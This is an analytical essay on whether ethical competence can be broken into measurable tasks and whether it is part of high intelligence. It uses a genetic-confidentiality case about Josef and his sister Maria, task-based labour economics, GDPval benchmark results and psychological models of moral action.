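# Can ethical competence be broken into tasks and measured, and is it part of high intelligence?

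## What do ethical competence, task and intelligence mean?

Ethical competence is the ability to notice, judge and respond to what matters morally, for the right reasons. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people acquire it as knowledge, as habit or in some other way. Professions such as medicine and nursing try to teach it, and computer scientists have recently begun to test AI systems for it. Trying to measure it raises two questions. Can it be divided into tasks that someone could score? And would a highly intelligent person or machine have it because of that intelligence? Much of the disagreement about both questions comes from different uses of "ethical competence", "task" and "intelligence", which a medical case helps to clarify.

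### The patient and his sister

Josef developed bowel cancer in his thirties, and his doctors diagnosed Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that makes bowel cancer and several other cancers more likely. He is estranged from his siblings. He won't tell them about the syndrome or let his doctors tell them, because his siblings would work out that he has had cancer. The doctors know from the family history he gave that his sister Maria has had bowel cancer too. She probably has the syndrome and may well not know it. If she has it, she also has a higher risk of womb cancer, which surgery could prevent. The doctors ask the hospital's ethics adviser whether they may tell her.

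Josef and Maria come from *Consent and confidentiality in genomic medicine* (Lucassen and Hall, 2019), a guide for British clinicians that suggests taking hard cases to experienced colleagues or to the hospital's ethics committee. According to *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation*, a 1983 survey found ethics committees in about 1% of American hospitals, and by 1998 more than 90% had one. Committee members advise patients, families and staff who are unsure or disagree about a question of values.

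The doctors' word "may" could mean legally or morally permitted. The law varies a good deal between countries. Phillips, Van Steijvoort and colleagues (2025) report in *Genomic findings with familial implications* that the American privacy rule forbids telling a relative without the patient's consent, France puts a duty to inform the family on the patient, and Belgium has no specific rule. Tiller and Otlowski (2025) explain in *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk* that Australian clinicians can notify a sister against the patient's wishes if that would lessen a serious threat to the sister's health, but they don't have to. A lawyer could tell an Australian doctor all of this, and the adviser would still have most of the work to do, because having discretion doesn't settle whether the doctor ought to tell the sister.

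The doctors' question also leaves out an option. Lucassen and Hall suggest that the doctors could trace Maria's family doctor and write to recommend a referral to a genetics service without saying where the information came from, though Maria might still guess. An adviser who treats the question as a plain yes or no and never thinks of this option has already done the job less well than she could have.

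### Judgement, conduct and theory

Moral judgement is working out what ought to be done in a case. The adviser exercises it if she concludes that Maria's doctor should get that letter. Moral conduct is what a person or system does when it has to act, whatever it says is right. For the adviser, that means whether she puts the advice in writing and defends it when Josef is furious, or leaves the file alone until he has gone home. Both differ from knowledge of ethical theory, which covers what Kant held about treating people merely as means, how a utilitarian adds up harms, and what the critics of each have said.

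Judgement and conduct can be hard to infer from each other. In *ABC v St George's*, which the English High Court decided in 2020, a woman known as ABC sued because her father's doctors had not told her that he had Huntington's disease, an incurable disorder that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting. He had refused to let them tell his daughters, and ABC argued that they should have overridden him. She was pregnant when he refused and learned of the disease only after giving birth. By then her sister was pregnant, and ABC did not tell her, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020). The judge gave this little weight, though she did think it unduly harsh to hold the hospital trust liable for reaching the same decision as ABC. ABC had just had terrible news and may have seen her sister's situation differently,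 so it would be unfair to call her a hypocrite. Still, someone who knew only her argument in court would have guessed wrongly about what she did.

Knowing ethical theory and judging cases well are also separate abilities, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. *A Proposed Model of Core Competencies for Research Ethics Consultants* reproduces a British list of skills for ethics consultants that classes ethical theory as knowledge, alongside clinical terms and disease processes. This seems right, because an examiner who asked the adviser to explain Kant's views would learn very little about how she would handle Maria, while a ward nurse who has never opened a philosophy book might see at once that Maria's health is at stake. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists the two abilities separately when it says that leading language models know the major systems of moral philosophy well enough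 to pass a graduate examination comfortably, and that they can pick out the morally relevant features of cases that are new to them.

Ethical competence includes judgement and response, and it also requires that they rest on morally relevant reasons. Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An adviser who recommends the letter because the hospital's lawyers fear a claim performs as well as one who recommends it because Maria could avoid a cancer. The difference is likely to show in the next case. If that patient has Huntington's disease, no operation will protect the relative, and Lucassen and Hall note that most people who look into a predictive test for it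 decide against having one. An adviser concerned with preventable harm will see that the reasons for sending a letter are now weaker, while one who copies last month's letter will not. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the same worry about AI as a "facsimile problem", in which a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning with nothing stable underneath.

Researchers define ethical competence differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which focuses on conduct and leaves out reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) limits it to weighing considerations and reaching judgements, and uses a separate term, moral agency, for acting for moral reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) defines it as identifying, understanding and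 responding to moral reasons, with moral reasoning as one essential part. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* attributes the conflicting conclusions drawn from tests of what models can do to these differences in definition. A broad definition that covers what someone notices, how they respond and their reasons is probably closest to what people want from an ethics adviser. It is also the hardest to test, because an answer does not show why someone gave it.

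### Tasks and their standards

A task is a bounded piece of work with given inputs, a product and a standard for judging the product. When someone adds up a bill, the inputs are the prices, the product is the total and the standard is arithmetic. The adviser's inputs are Josef's diagnosis, his refusal and his reasons for it, the family history, the law and the professional guidance. Her product is a written recommendation, but the standard for judging it is harder to find.

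Some parts of the work can be checked. Lucassen and Hall set out what a clinician should generally do before breaking a confidence. The clinician should first ask whether a breach is necessary and, if it is, try to get the patient's consent. Failing that, the clinician should discuss the case with experienced colleagues, tell the patient what they intend to do and why, contact the relative if that is practical, disclose as little as possible, and record how they weighed the matter. Anyone with the file could check whether somebody told Josef, but they couldn't tell from the file alone whether the clinician had weighed the matter correctly. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows disclosure where silence may expose others to death or serious harm, but as Lucassen and Hall point out, it does not define how much risk is enough.

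The judge in *ABC* had to find some standard. She held that the trust treating ABC's father had a duty to balance ABC's interest in knowing against his confidentiality, and then asked whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support the outcome. The expert witnesses disagreed, and the psychiatrists' guidelines were stricter about confidentiality than the General Medical Council's. The judge found "room for reasonable disagreement" and no breach of duty. In the case of ABC's sister, an ethics committee had voted by a majority against disclosure, and NHS Resolution's *Case of note* records that the judge was satisfied with the balancing there too.

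By that standard, two advisers could send the doctors opposite recommendations about Maria and both could pass. This suits the law of negligence, which has to decide who should pay damages, but it works much less well as a test for ranking advisers or AI models. It identifies those that are careless or absurd but doesn't distinguish among the rest.

In *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, Shea (2024) distinguishes between hospital ethics that aims at moral truth ("Real Ethics") and hospital ethics that aims at conformity with the consensus in law, policy and the profession ("Conventional Ethics"). He argues that Conventional Ethics dominates American practice and harms it. Scoring whether a recommendation matches the consensus is fairly easy. Whether there is also a moral truth, independent of the consensus, for it to match is a question for metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what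 moral claims are and what could make them true.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is right, there may be a fact about whether the doctors ought to tell Maria, and every ethics committee could be wrong about it.

Anti-realists deny this, either because they think moral claims express attitudes or because they think such claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society. They can still call one adviser better than another, for example for being consistent or getting the medical facts right, but the standard then comes from people.

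Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. If the adviser says that Maria ought to know but feels no motivation to tell her, an internalist will doubt that the adviser is sincere.

### Three senses of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. Three fundamentally different ideas of intelligence matter for ethics.

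The oldest is the general factor, or g. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the common factor calculated from that pattern. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their g multiplied by the test's "loading", a number for how strongly the test depends on g, plus a part specific to that test. In Raven's matrices, for example, the test-taker sees a short sequence of shapes and chooses the one that comes next. People who score well on these puzzles also tend to score well on vocabulary tests, though the two look very different, and Legg and Hutter count Raven's among the most g-loaded tests available. The factor describes differences between people. An IQ score likewise places a person within a group, which is why Legg and Hutter thought it a poor measure for machines.

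For machines they wanted an absolute measure, and they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever goals one has. They also gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. The environment supplies the reward, and no term in the formula depends on whether the reward is worth having. A clinician who wants Maria in a screening clinic by Friday and a brother who wants her never to find out could be equally intelligent in this sense.

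General intelligence is high ability across nearly all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive abilities are far beyond those of humans "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). Such a system would read Josef's test results better than the best geneticist, know the privacy statutes better than the best lawyer, talk with him more skilfully than the best counsellor, and be as far ahead in physics and chess. Müller and Cannon expect such an intellect to be able to reflect on its own goals, as people do. Instrumental intelligence doesn't require this ability, since a chess program can keep getting stronger indefinitely without evaluating whether to play chess.

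### What the two questions ask

Ethical competence divides into tasks if each part of work like the adviser's has inputs, a product and a standard, and if the parts add up to the whole. Whether intelligence brings ethical competence with it depends on how one defines intelligence.

If intelligence means g, whether ethics is part of it is a statistical question about people. We could test this by giving several hundred advisers a set of mental tests along with a sound test of moral judgement, and measuring how heavily the moral test loads on g. The answer could easily be "partly". Legg and Hutter describe a popular view that places g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities, such as an ear for music, below it. Moral judgement might be another of these abilities. We could infer little about machines from such a result, because g summarises variation among humans. The result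 also wouldn't show how high scorers behave outside the test.

Instrumental intelligence can serve any goal, so by definition it does not include having good goals. Bostrom (2012) uses this sense in *The Superintelligent Will* when he proposes the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to mean more than this. The definition leaves open how much a very good planner would have to understand about ethics in order to plan. Josef, for example, would keep his secret better if he could predict what his doctors will think they owe Maria. Whether such understanding would ever change what the planner wants is a separate question.

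One question about general intelligence is whether moral judgement is among its domains. To a realist, ethics can look like a subject in which one may be more or less right, as in genetics. It would then be odd for an intellect far beyond ours to be hopeless at ethics alone, although Bostrom's "virtually" allows for exceptions. An anti-realist may grant that the system would predict an ethics committee's vote perfectly and wonder what else there is to be good at. Even a realist who is sure that the system would judge Maria's case correctly needs a further premise, perhaps motivational internalism, to conclude that it would act on that judgement.

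The two questions are linked because, if all of the adviser's work could be divided into cognitive tasks, each with a standard, a system with high ability at nearly every cognitive task could presumably do her job one task at a time. This inference fails if some part of the work has no standard, or if the work cannot be divided into tasks.

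## Can human activities be broken into tasks?

Breaking an activity into tasks can mean describing it as a list, dividing the items among different people or machines, or scoring each item to get a score for the whole. Almost any activity can be described as a list. Comforting a bereaved friend, for example, might consist of turning up, listening, making tea and ringing again the following week. But it would be strange to divide these tasks among four people, and someone could do all four well and still not comfort the friend.

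Tasks that can be scored separately can't always be performed separately either, and vice versa. A driving examiner marks steering and braking separately, but it would be dangerous for one person to steer while another braked. Three novelists could each write a chapter of a book separately, but a critic would struggle to grade the last chapter without reading the others. So a list of what ethics advisers do wouldn't show that a team of specialists could replace an adviser, or that adding up marks for each item would give a fair mark for her advice.

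### Work as a list of tasks

Economists study how computers affect jobs by breaking the jobs into tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why industries that adopted computers employed more graduates. They treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. They classed monitoring the temperature of a steel line as routine, and driving through city traffic or reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine.

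In their model, output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds C to L_R, so computers can directly replace routine workers. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more productive as computers get cheaper and firms buy more of them. Suppose β is one half and the economy has 100 units each of routine and nonroutine input. Output is 100. If cheap computers raise the routine input to 400, output doubles to 200, but with no nonroutine labour it would be zero.

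Autor and colleagues tested the model with data on workers from 1960 to 1998 and the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of what each job requires. From the 1970s, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, but couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

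This is good evidence that employers can separate some tasks from a job and give them to machines. It is weaker evidence that whole jobs can be broken down this way, because the remaining tasks were the ones nobody knew how to specify.

The Dictionary's successor is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates them for relevance, importance and frequency. The ratings show which tasks matter more than others, but not which tasks must be done well before others can be.

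### How GDPval turns occupations into graded work

OpenAI used O*NET to build GDPval, a test of whether AI models can produce the kind of work that professionals are paid for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they picked up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had an AI model classify each O*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by their O*NET ratings, were digital. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, pharmacists, social workers and registered nurses.

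Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a product to deliver, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The writers matched their requests to O*NET tasks, and other experts reviewed each task they wrote about five times. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of them.

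To grade the work, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled products by a human and a model. Each comparison takes over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. Graders consider accuracy, structure, style and relevance, but they give one overall ranking, so the work is not divided into parts smaller than the product. The standard is in effect a colleague's preference, and two human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

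The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). These results are strong evidence that machines can carry out a good deal of professional work as separate tasks, and that people can score it that way.

However, Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and any task that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal information or communication between people. Nursing counts as a digital occupation under the 60% rule, but GDPval tests only the part of nursing that can be done with digital files. The ethics adviser's written recommendation about Maria might also qualify as a GDPval task, but her conversation with Josef would not. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that most jobs are more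 than a collection of tasks that someone could write down.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET's categories. They prefer tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scores 12% on their test. The two tests use different scales, so the scores of 12 and 84.9 can't be compared directly, and neither is the share of human work that AI can do.

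OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that larger GDPval gains went with faster growth in business use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that the correlation was 0.34 across 19 kinds of department. With only 19 data points, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that better task scores lead people to use a model more at work.

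### General ability as a set of services

If machines can do tasks separately, enough of these machines together might amount to general intelligence. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that studies of superintelligence typically imagine something like a single mind pursuing goals. His alternative was "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that each perform tasks for someone.

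A fixed set of services wouldn't be general, because somebody would eventually need a service that wasn't in it. Drexler's answer is that machines could also do the work of developing new services. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January workshop, describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". Once machines can do those tasks, they can build new services as they are needed, and also improve the methods for building them. The whole set could then do anything a general intelligence could, without any one system that is good at everything.

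One difficulty is that somebody has to work out which services a situation calls for, and in what order. Drexler could reply that planning is another service. That answer seems fine for a warehouse, where the owner knows what she wants moved, but less helpful when nobody has realised that there is anything to plan.

AI has also developed rather differently from Drexler's 2019 account. OpenAI tested a single model, GPT-5.5, on work from all 44 GDPval occupations, without first building separate services for occupations such as law and nursing. Still, a company that gives such a model one bounded job at a time is using it much as Drexler described.

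### Tacit knowledge and noticing

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor and colleagues quote him to explain why some everyday tasks had been hard to automate. An experienced driver can't fully explain how she judges a gap in traffic, so a programmer can't turn her explanation into rules.

Tacit knowledge is now a much weaker objection to automating tasks. Machines can read handwriting and drive taxis through cities because engineers trained them on examples instead of writing out the rules. This matters for ethics because some philosophers deny that moral judgement can be reduced to rules. Tacit knowledge doesn't prevent scoring either, since a passenger can tell a good drive from a bad one without knowing how the driver did it.

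The objection is stronger when the unspoken knowledge concerns particular people and places. An adviser may know that one surgeon always overstates risks, and never think to put this in a file. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Later models are probably better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. But a model can only ask about gaps it detects.

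Noticing a problem is harder to turn into a task, because setting a task usually requires someone to have noticed the problem already. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on messy tax work by a company that sells AI training data, includes a client called Anna who wants to sell her condo. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be the better sale date for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't tell her, as a good accountant would have, that she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past around the end of August 2027.

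Surge AI can score this omission because the people who wrote the case knew about the deadline. An examiner can test noticing by hiding something in a file and seeing who finds it. Putting it on the worker's list of tasks would give it away, and "look out for anything unusual" is an odd task because nobody can say when it is finished. The examiner also can't hide a problem she hasn't noticed herself. For example, an examiner who thought the doctors' question about Maria needed a yes or no answer would give no marks for the idea of writing to Maria's doctor without naming the source.

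### When one step depends on another

Suppose a piece of work has ten steps, all ten have to go right, and a worker gets each one right 95% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Someone who gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time would complete the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time. With twenty steps, it would be about 36%. To complete the ten-step job correctly 95% of the time, they would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

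Mistakes at different steps are often related, which can greatly change the success rate for the whole job. If all the mistakes fall on the same unusually difficult jobs, the worker could complete up to 95% of the jobs. If no two mistakes ever fall on the same job, the worker would complete 50%. The scores for the individual steps would be the same either way, so they don't determine the score for the whole job. If a colleague catches and corrects half of the mistakes at each step, the success rate rises to 97.5% per step and about 78% for the whole job. People do a lot of this checking informally, which is probably how long projects get finished.

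In the 2025 GDPval results, models did best against human experts on tasks that take under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. This would happen if models' mistakes accumulated faster than experts' do, though longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, provides more direct evidence. It compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the separate tasks in its own version of GDPval, and on multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's on the GDPval tasks and about 90 points higher on the projects. On the usual Elo scale, which converts a rating gap into an expected share of wins, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol on the GDPval tasks and about 63% on the projects. Anyone who picked a model for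 a long project by its score on separate tasks would have picked the weaker one. However, Astra took far fewer turns than Sol on the GDPval tasks, so it may simply have done less work on them.

### Responsibility over time

After the adviser sends the letter, Maria's doctor might never reply, Josef might change his mind, or Maria might turn out to have moved abroad. A manager could add "check for a reply after three weeks" to the list of tasks, but whoever is responsible for the case has to deal with whatever happens, including things nobody listed. GDPval doesn't test this, because each of its tasks ends when the model hands over the product. An examiner could follow a case for a year and judge how well the adviser looked after it, but she would then be scoring the whole job rather than separate tasks.

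Responsibility also limits how much time people save by handing over tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens when an expert tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the work by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R is the reviewing time, w is the chance that the product is good enough, and H is the time the expert would take to do it alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. The total comes to about 360 minutes, so a model that worked 90 times as fast as the expert saved only about 11% of the expert's time. Even with a model whose work was always good enough, the expert would finish less than four times as fast, because of the reviewing.

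An employer who skips the review risks missing serious mistakes. When other experts examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes, and someone has to take responsibility for them.

### Why experts gave jobs later dates than tasks

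AI researchers once seemed to think that automating every job would take far longer than automating every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey included questions about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116, about 70 years later than for all tasks. An earlier survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar pattern, with the automation of all occupations forecast to be 122 years away.

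The two dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, and occupations consist of tasks, then people can't be better at any occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents had to consider only what would be feasible when they answered the question about occupations. They also had to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury.

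The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, though perhaps the researchers also believed that there is more to a job than its tasks, for reasons like those above. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may think of many more obstacles than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. The forecasts were also too unstable to be a good basis for a theory of jobs. The 2022 survey had put the date for all occupations at 2164, so it moved by 48 years in a single year.

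*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a different survey, which asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could take over. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Even at 99%, nearly every job would still need a person if the remaining 1% of tasks were spread thinly across the economy.

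All of these forecasts predate the models that now match professionals on most GDPval tasks, so the dates are mainly of historical interest. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from the research group's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch may be a demanding employer, but GDPval scores of over 80% would lead one to expect much better results.

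## What would the tasks of ethics be?

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which certifies hospital ethics advisers, has already broken their job into tasks. Its *Handbook May 2021* (2021) lists 38 tasks, based on interviews, surveys and observation of working advisers. Only one of these is offering recommendations. The tasks fall into four groups, each with a share of the certification exam: assessment, which includes gathering facts and identifying the central ethical question (32%); analysis (28%); process, which includes chairing meetings, building trust and keeping records (27%); and evaluation of the service (13%).

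Hospital managers also chair meetings and keep records, so this list doesn't show which parts of the job are ethics. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to list the parts of ethical competence, and their lists differ a good deal. *The notion of moral competence in the scientific literature* (Martin, Mörch and Figoli, 2023) found that researchers mention many elements, most often judgement. It calls moral competence a "thin" concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts such as "good" that evaluate something without describing it much. If this is right, researchers can choose fairly freely what to include, and the purpose of each list matters.

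### Four lists

The psychologist James Rest proposed in 1983 that moral action has four components. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* describes the first, sensitivity, as recognising a moral problem and understanding how events lead to harm, and the second, judgement, as deciding which action is most justifiable. Motivation is putting moral values ahead of others, such as money or a quiet life, and character is having the persistence and courage to carry out the decision. Educators have used the model for decades to list skills they can teach. Narvaez (2017), for example, describes experts in sensitivity as quick and accurate at reading a situation and working out what part they might play in it.

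The components don't have to come in order, since someone may notice a problem only while trying to justify a decision. They also seem to be fairly separate abilities. Researchers who tested students on all four found only low correlations between the scores. Even so, Bebeau writes in *The defining issues test and the four component model* that most studies of professional education measure only judgement. One reason, according to NASPA's *Why Use the Four Component Model to Examine Moral Character Development*, is that researchers have a convenient questionnaire for judgement, the Defining Issues Test.

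The psychologist Robert Sternberg, in *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning*, divides ethical action into eight steps. A person has to notice that something is happening, see that it has an ethical side, decide that this is important enough to respond to, and accept that they are responsible for responding. They then find an ethical rule that might apply, work out what it requires in this case, prepare for the repercussions, and act. Sternberg started from research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that bystanders tend not to help if they think someone else might. In ASCD's *Ethics from Thought to Action*, he argues that people who miss a step are unlikely to act ethically, however intelligent or well trained in ethics they are.

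The steps are probably not all necessary. Someone who jumps into a pond after a drowning child probably hasn't looked for an abstract rule first. The model works better as a list of places where people go wrong. Sternberg's examples include dismissing a genocide as a civil war, at step 2, and deciding that it is somebody else's problem, at step 4. A written ethics exam would probably miss both mistakes, because it would mostly test steps 5 and 6.

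Some philosophers describe ethical competence as mastery of methods instead of a series of steps. They group the methods under information, vividness and coherence, which roughly mean getting the facts right, imagining clearly what each outcome would be like for the people involved, and checking that one's judgements fit together. The ethics adviser in Josef's case could, in any order, reread the family history, picture Maria learning that surgery would have prevented her womb cancer, and ask whether she would give the same advice if Maria were the one keeping the secret. These methods are meant to help people reach justified decisions, so the account barely covers how to carry them out.

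*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* lists four abilities to test in AI models: identifying morally relevant facts, converting those facts into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and making a reasonable recommendation that fits the weighing. Kilov and colleagues give a similar list of five, which usefully adds recognising what further information one needs.

| Part of the work | Rest | Sternberg | Methods account | *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* |
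|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out the facts | Part of sensitivity | Not listed | Information | Not listed |
| Noticing what matters morally | Sensitivity | Steps 1–3 | Vividness, in part | Identify relevant facts |
| Turning facts into reasons | Judgement | Step 5 | Not listed separately | Convert facts into considerations |
| Weighing and deciding | Judgement | Step 6 | Coherence | Weigh considerations, recommend |
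| Being moved to act | Motivation | Step 4 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Carrying the act through | Character | Steps 7–8 | Not listed | Not listed |

The last two rows show the main disagreement. Rest and Sternberg wanted to explain moral action, including why people who know what is right often fail to do it, so they had to include motivation and follow-through. Researchers who test AI models usually give them a written case and read the answer, so the model has nothing to carry out. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. In all but one, researchers tested verdicts, and in 33 they also asked for justifications, but only two papers used interactive scenarios.

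This leaves an odd gap between some researchers' definitions and their tests. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence in terms of conduct, yet someone could do all five of their tasks perfectly without ever acting on the answers. Snoswell and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on whether models understand moral reasons, though they ultimately care about how models behave.

One reason to leave motivation out is that it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to have any. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term covers only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But an examiner can check whether an AI agent that recommends a letter to Maria's doctor also sends it, without settling whether the agent is concerned about her. The uncertainty about motivation is therefore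 a good reason to drop "being moved to act" from a list of tasks for AI systems, but not "carrying the act through".

All four lists also leave out explaining a decision to someone who disagrees with it, which takes up a good deal of an ethics adviser's time.

### The tasks in Josef and Maria's case

The adviser starts with the facts, and her product is a summary of the case. Geneticists and lawyers could check it. For example, how likely is it that Maria has Lynch syndrome? Josef almost certainly inherited it from a parent, which gives each of his siblings a 50% chance. But Maria has also had bowel cancer. Suppose that people with the syndrome are ten times as likely as other people to have had bowel cancer by her age. Her chance of having the syndrome is then

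(0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

An adviser who wrote "50%" in her summary would be making a mistake, and a geneticist could show her why.

Next she lists what she doesn't know: whether Maria has already had a genetic test, whether Maria has had her womb removed for some other reason, and whether Josef would object to a letter that didn't mention him. A colleague could judge each question by whether any answer to it would change the advice. If Maria already knows from a test that she has the syndrome, there may be nothing left to tell her. The scoring guidelines for *MoReBench* (2025), a set of moral cases for testing AI models, similarly include whether an answer avoids unwarranted assumptions. Judging when the adviser has asked enough is harder, because Maria remains at risk while the adviser investigates.

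The third product is a list of the people the decision affects. It includes Josef, Maria, their other siblings, and the siblings' children, who each have a 50% chance of inheriting the syndrome from a parent who has it. A geneticist could check these names against the family tree. The decision may also affect future patients, who might hide their family history if they hear that doctors share it. Whether to count them is partly a moral question, so the adviser would need another experienced ethicist, or perhaps a patients' representative, to check the list.

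The adviser then has to turn the facts into reasons. It is a medical fact that surgery can prevent womb cancer, and this becomes a reason when she adds that it counts in favour of telling Maria. She produces a list of statements like this, each linking a fact to an option. Some links are much less obvious. Josef's estrangement from his siblings might mean that disclosure would seriously harm him, or only that he would find it unpleasant. Clinicians, ethicists and thoughtful people with no training could all judge whether the links are sensible.

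Weighing produces an explanation of which reasons are strongest. Kilov and colleagues asked AI models to weight each feature of a case, with the weights adding up to 100. The adviser might give 60 to Maria's health, 30 to Josef's confidentiality and 10 to his trust in his doctors. A colleague could check that her explanation matches these numbers, but no geneticist or lawyer could tell her that the 60 should have been 45. The best judges are probably people who have dealt with similar cases and seen how they turned out, though these people may well disagree.

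The recommendation is a page of advice, perhaps to send Maria's doctor the letter that doesn't name its source. A lawyer could check whether this is legal, the doctors could say whether it is practical, and any careful reader could check whether it follows from the weighing. If the adviser gives Maria's health 60 out of 100 and then recommends silence, she should explain why. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* concedes that marking answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, doesn't properly test this connection between weighing and recommendation. It also treats listing what a good answer should cover as a different task from writing the answer, so someone could be good at listing considerations and poor at giving advice.

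Then she has to explain the recommendation to Josef, who won't like it. The product of this task is a conversation, and Josef can say whether she listened and whether he understood her. His agreement is a poor measure of her work, though, because an adviser might get it by lying. ASBH suggests satisfaction and conflict resolution as possible criteria for evaluating consultations, but Josef could leave furious even if she did everything right. It would be better to have a colleague sit in and judge whether she gave him the real reasons in terms he could follow.

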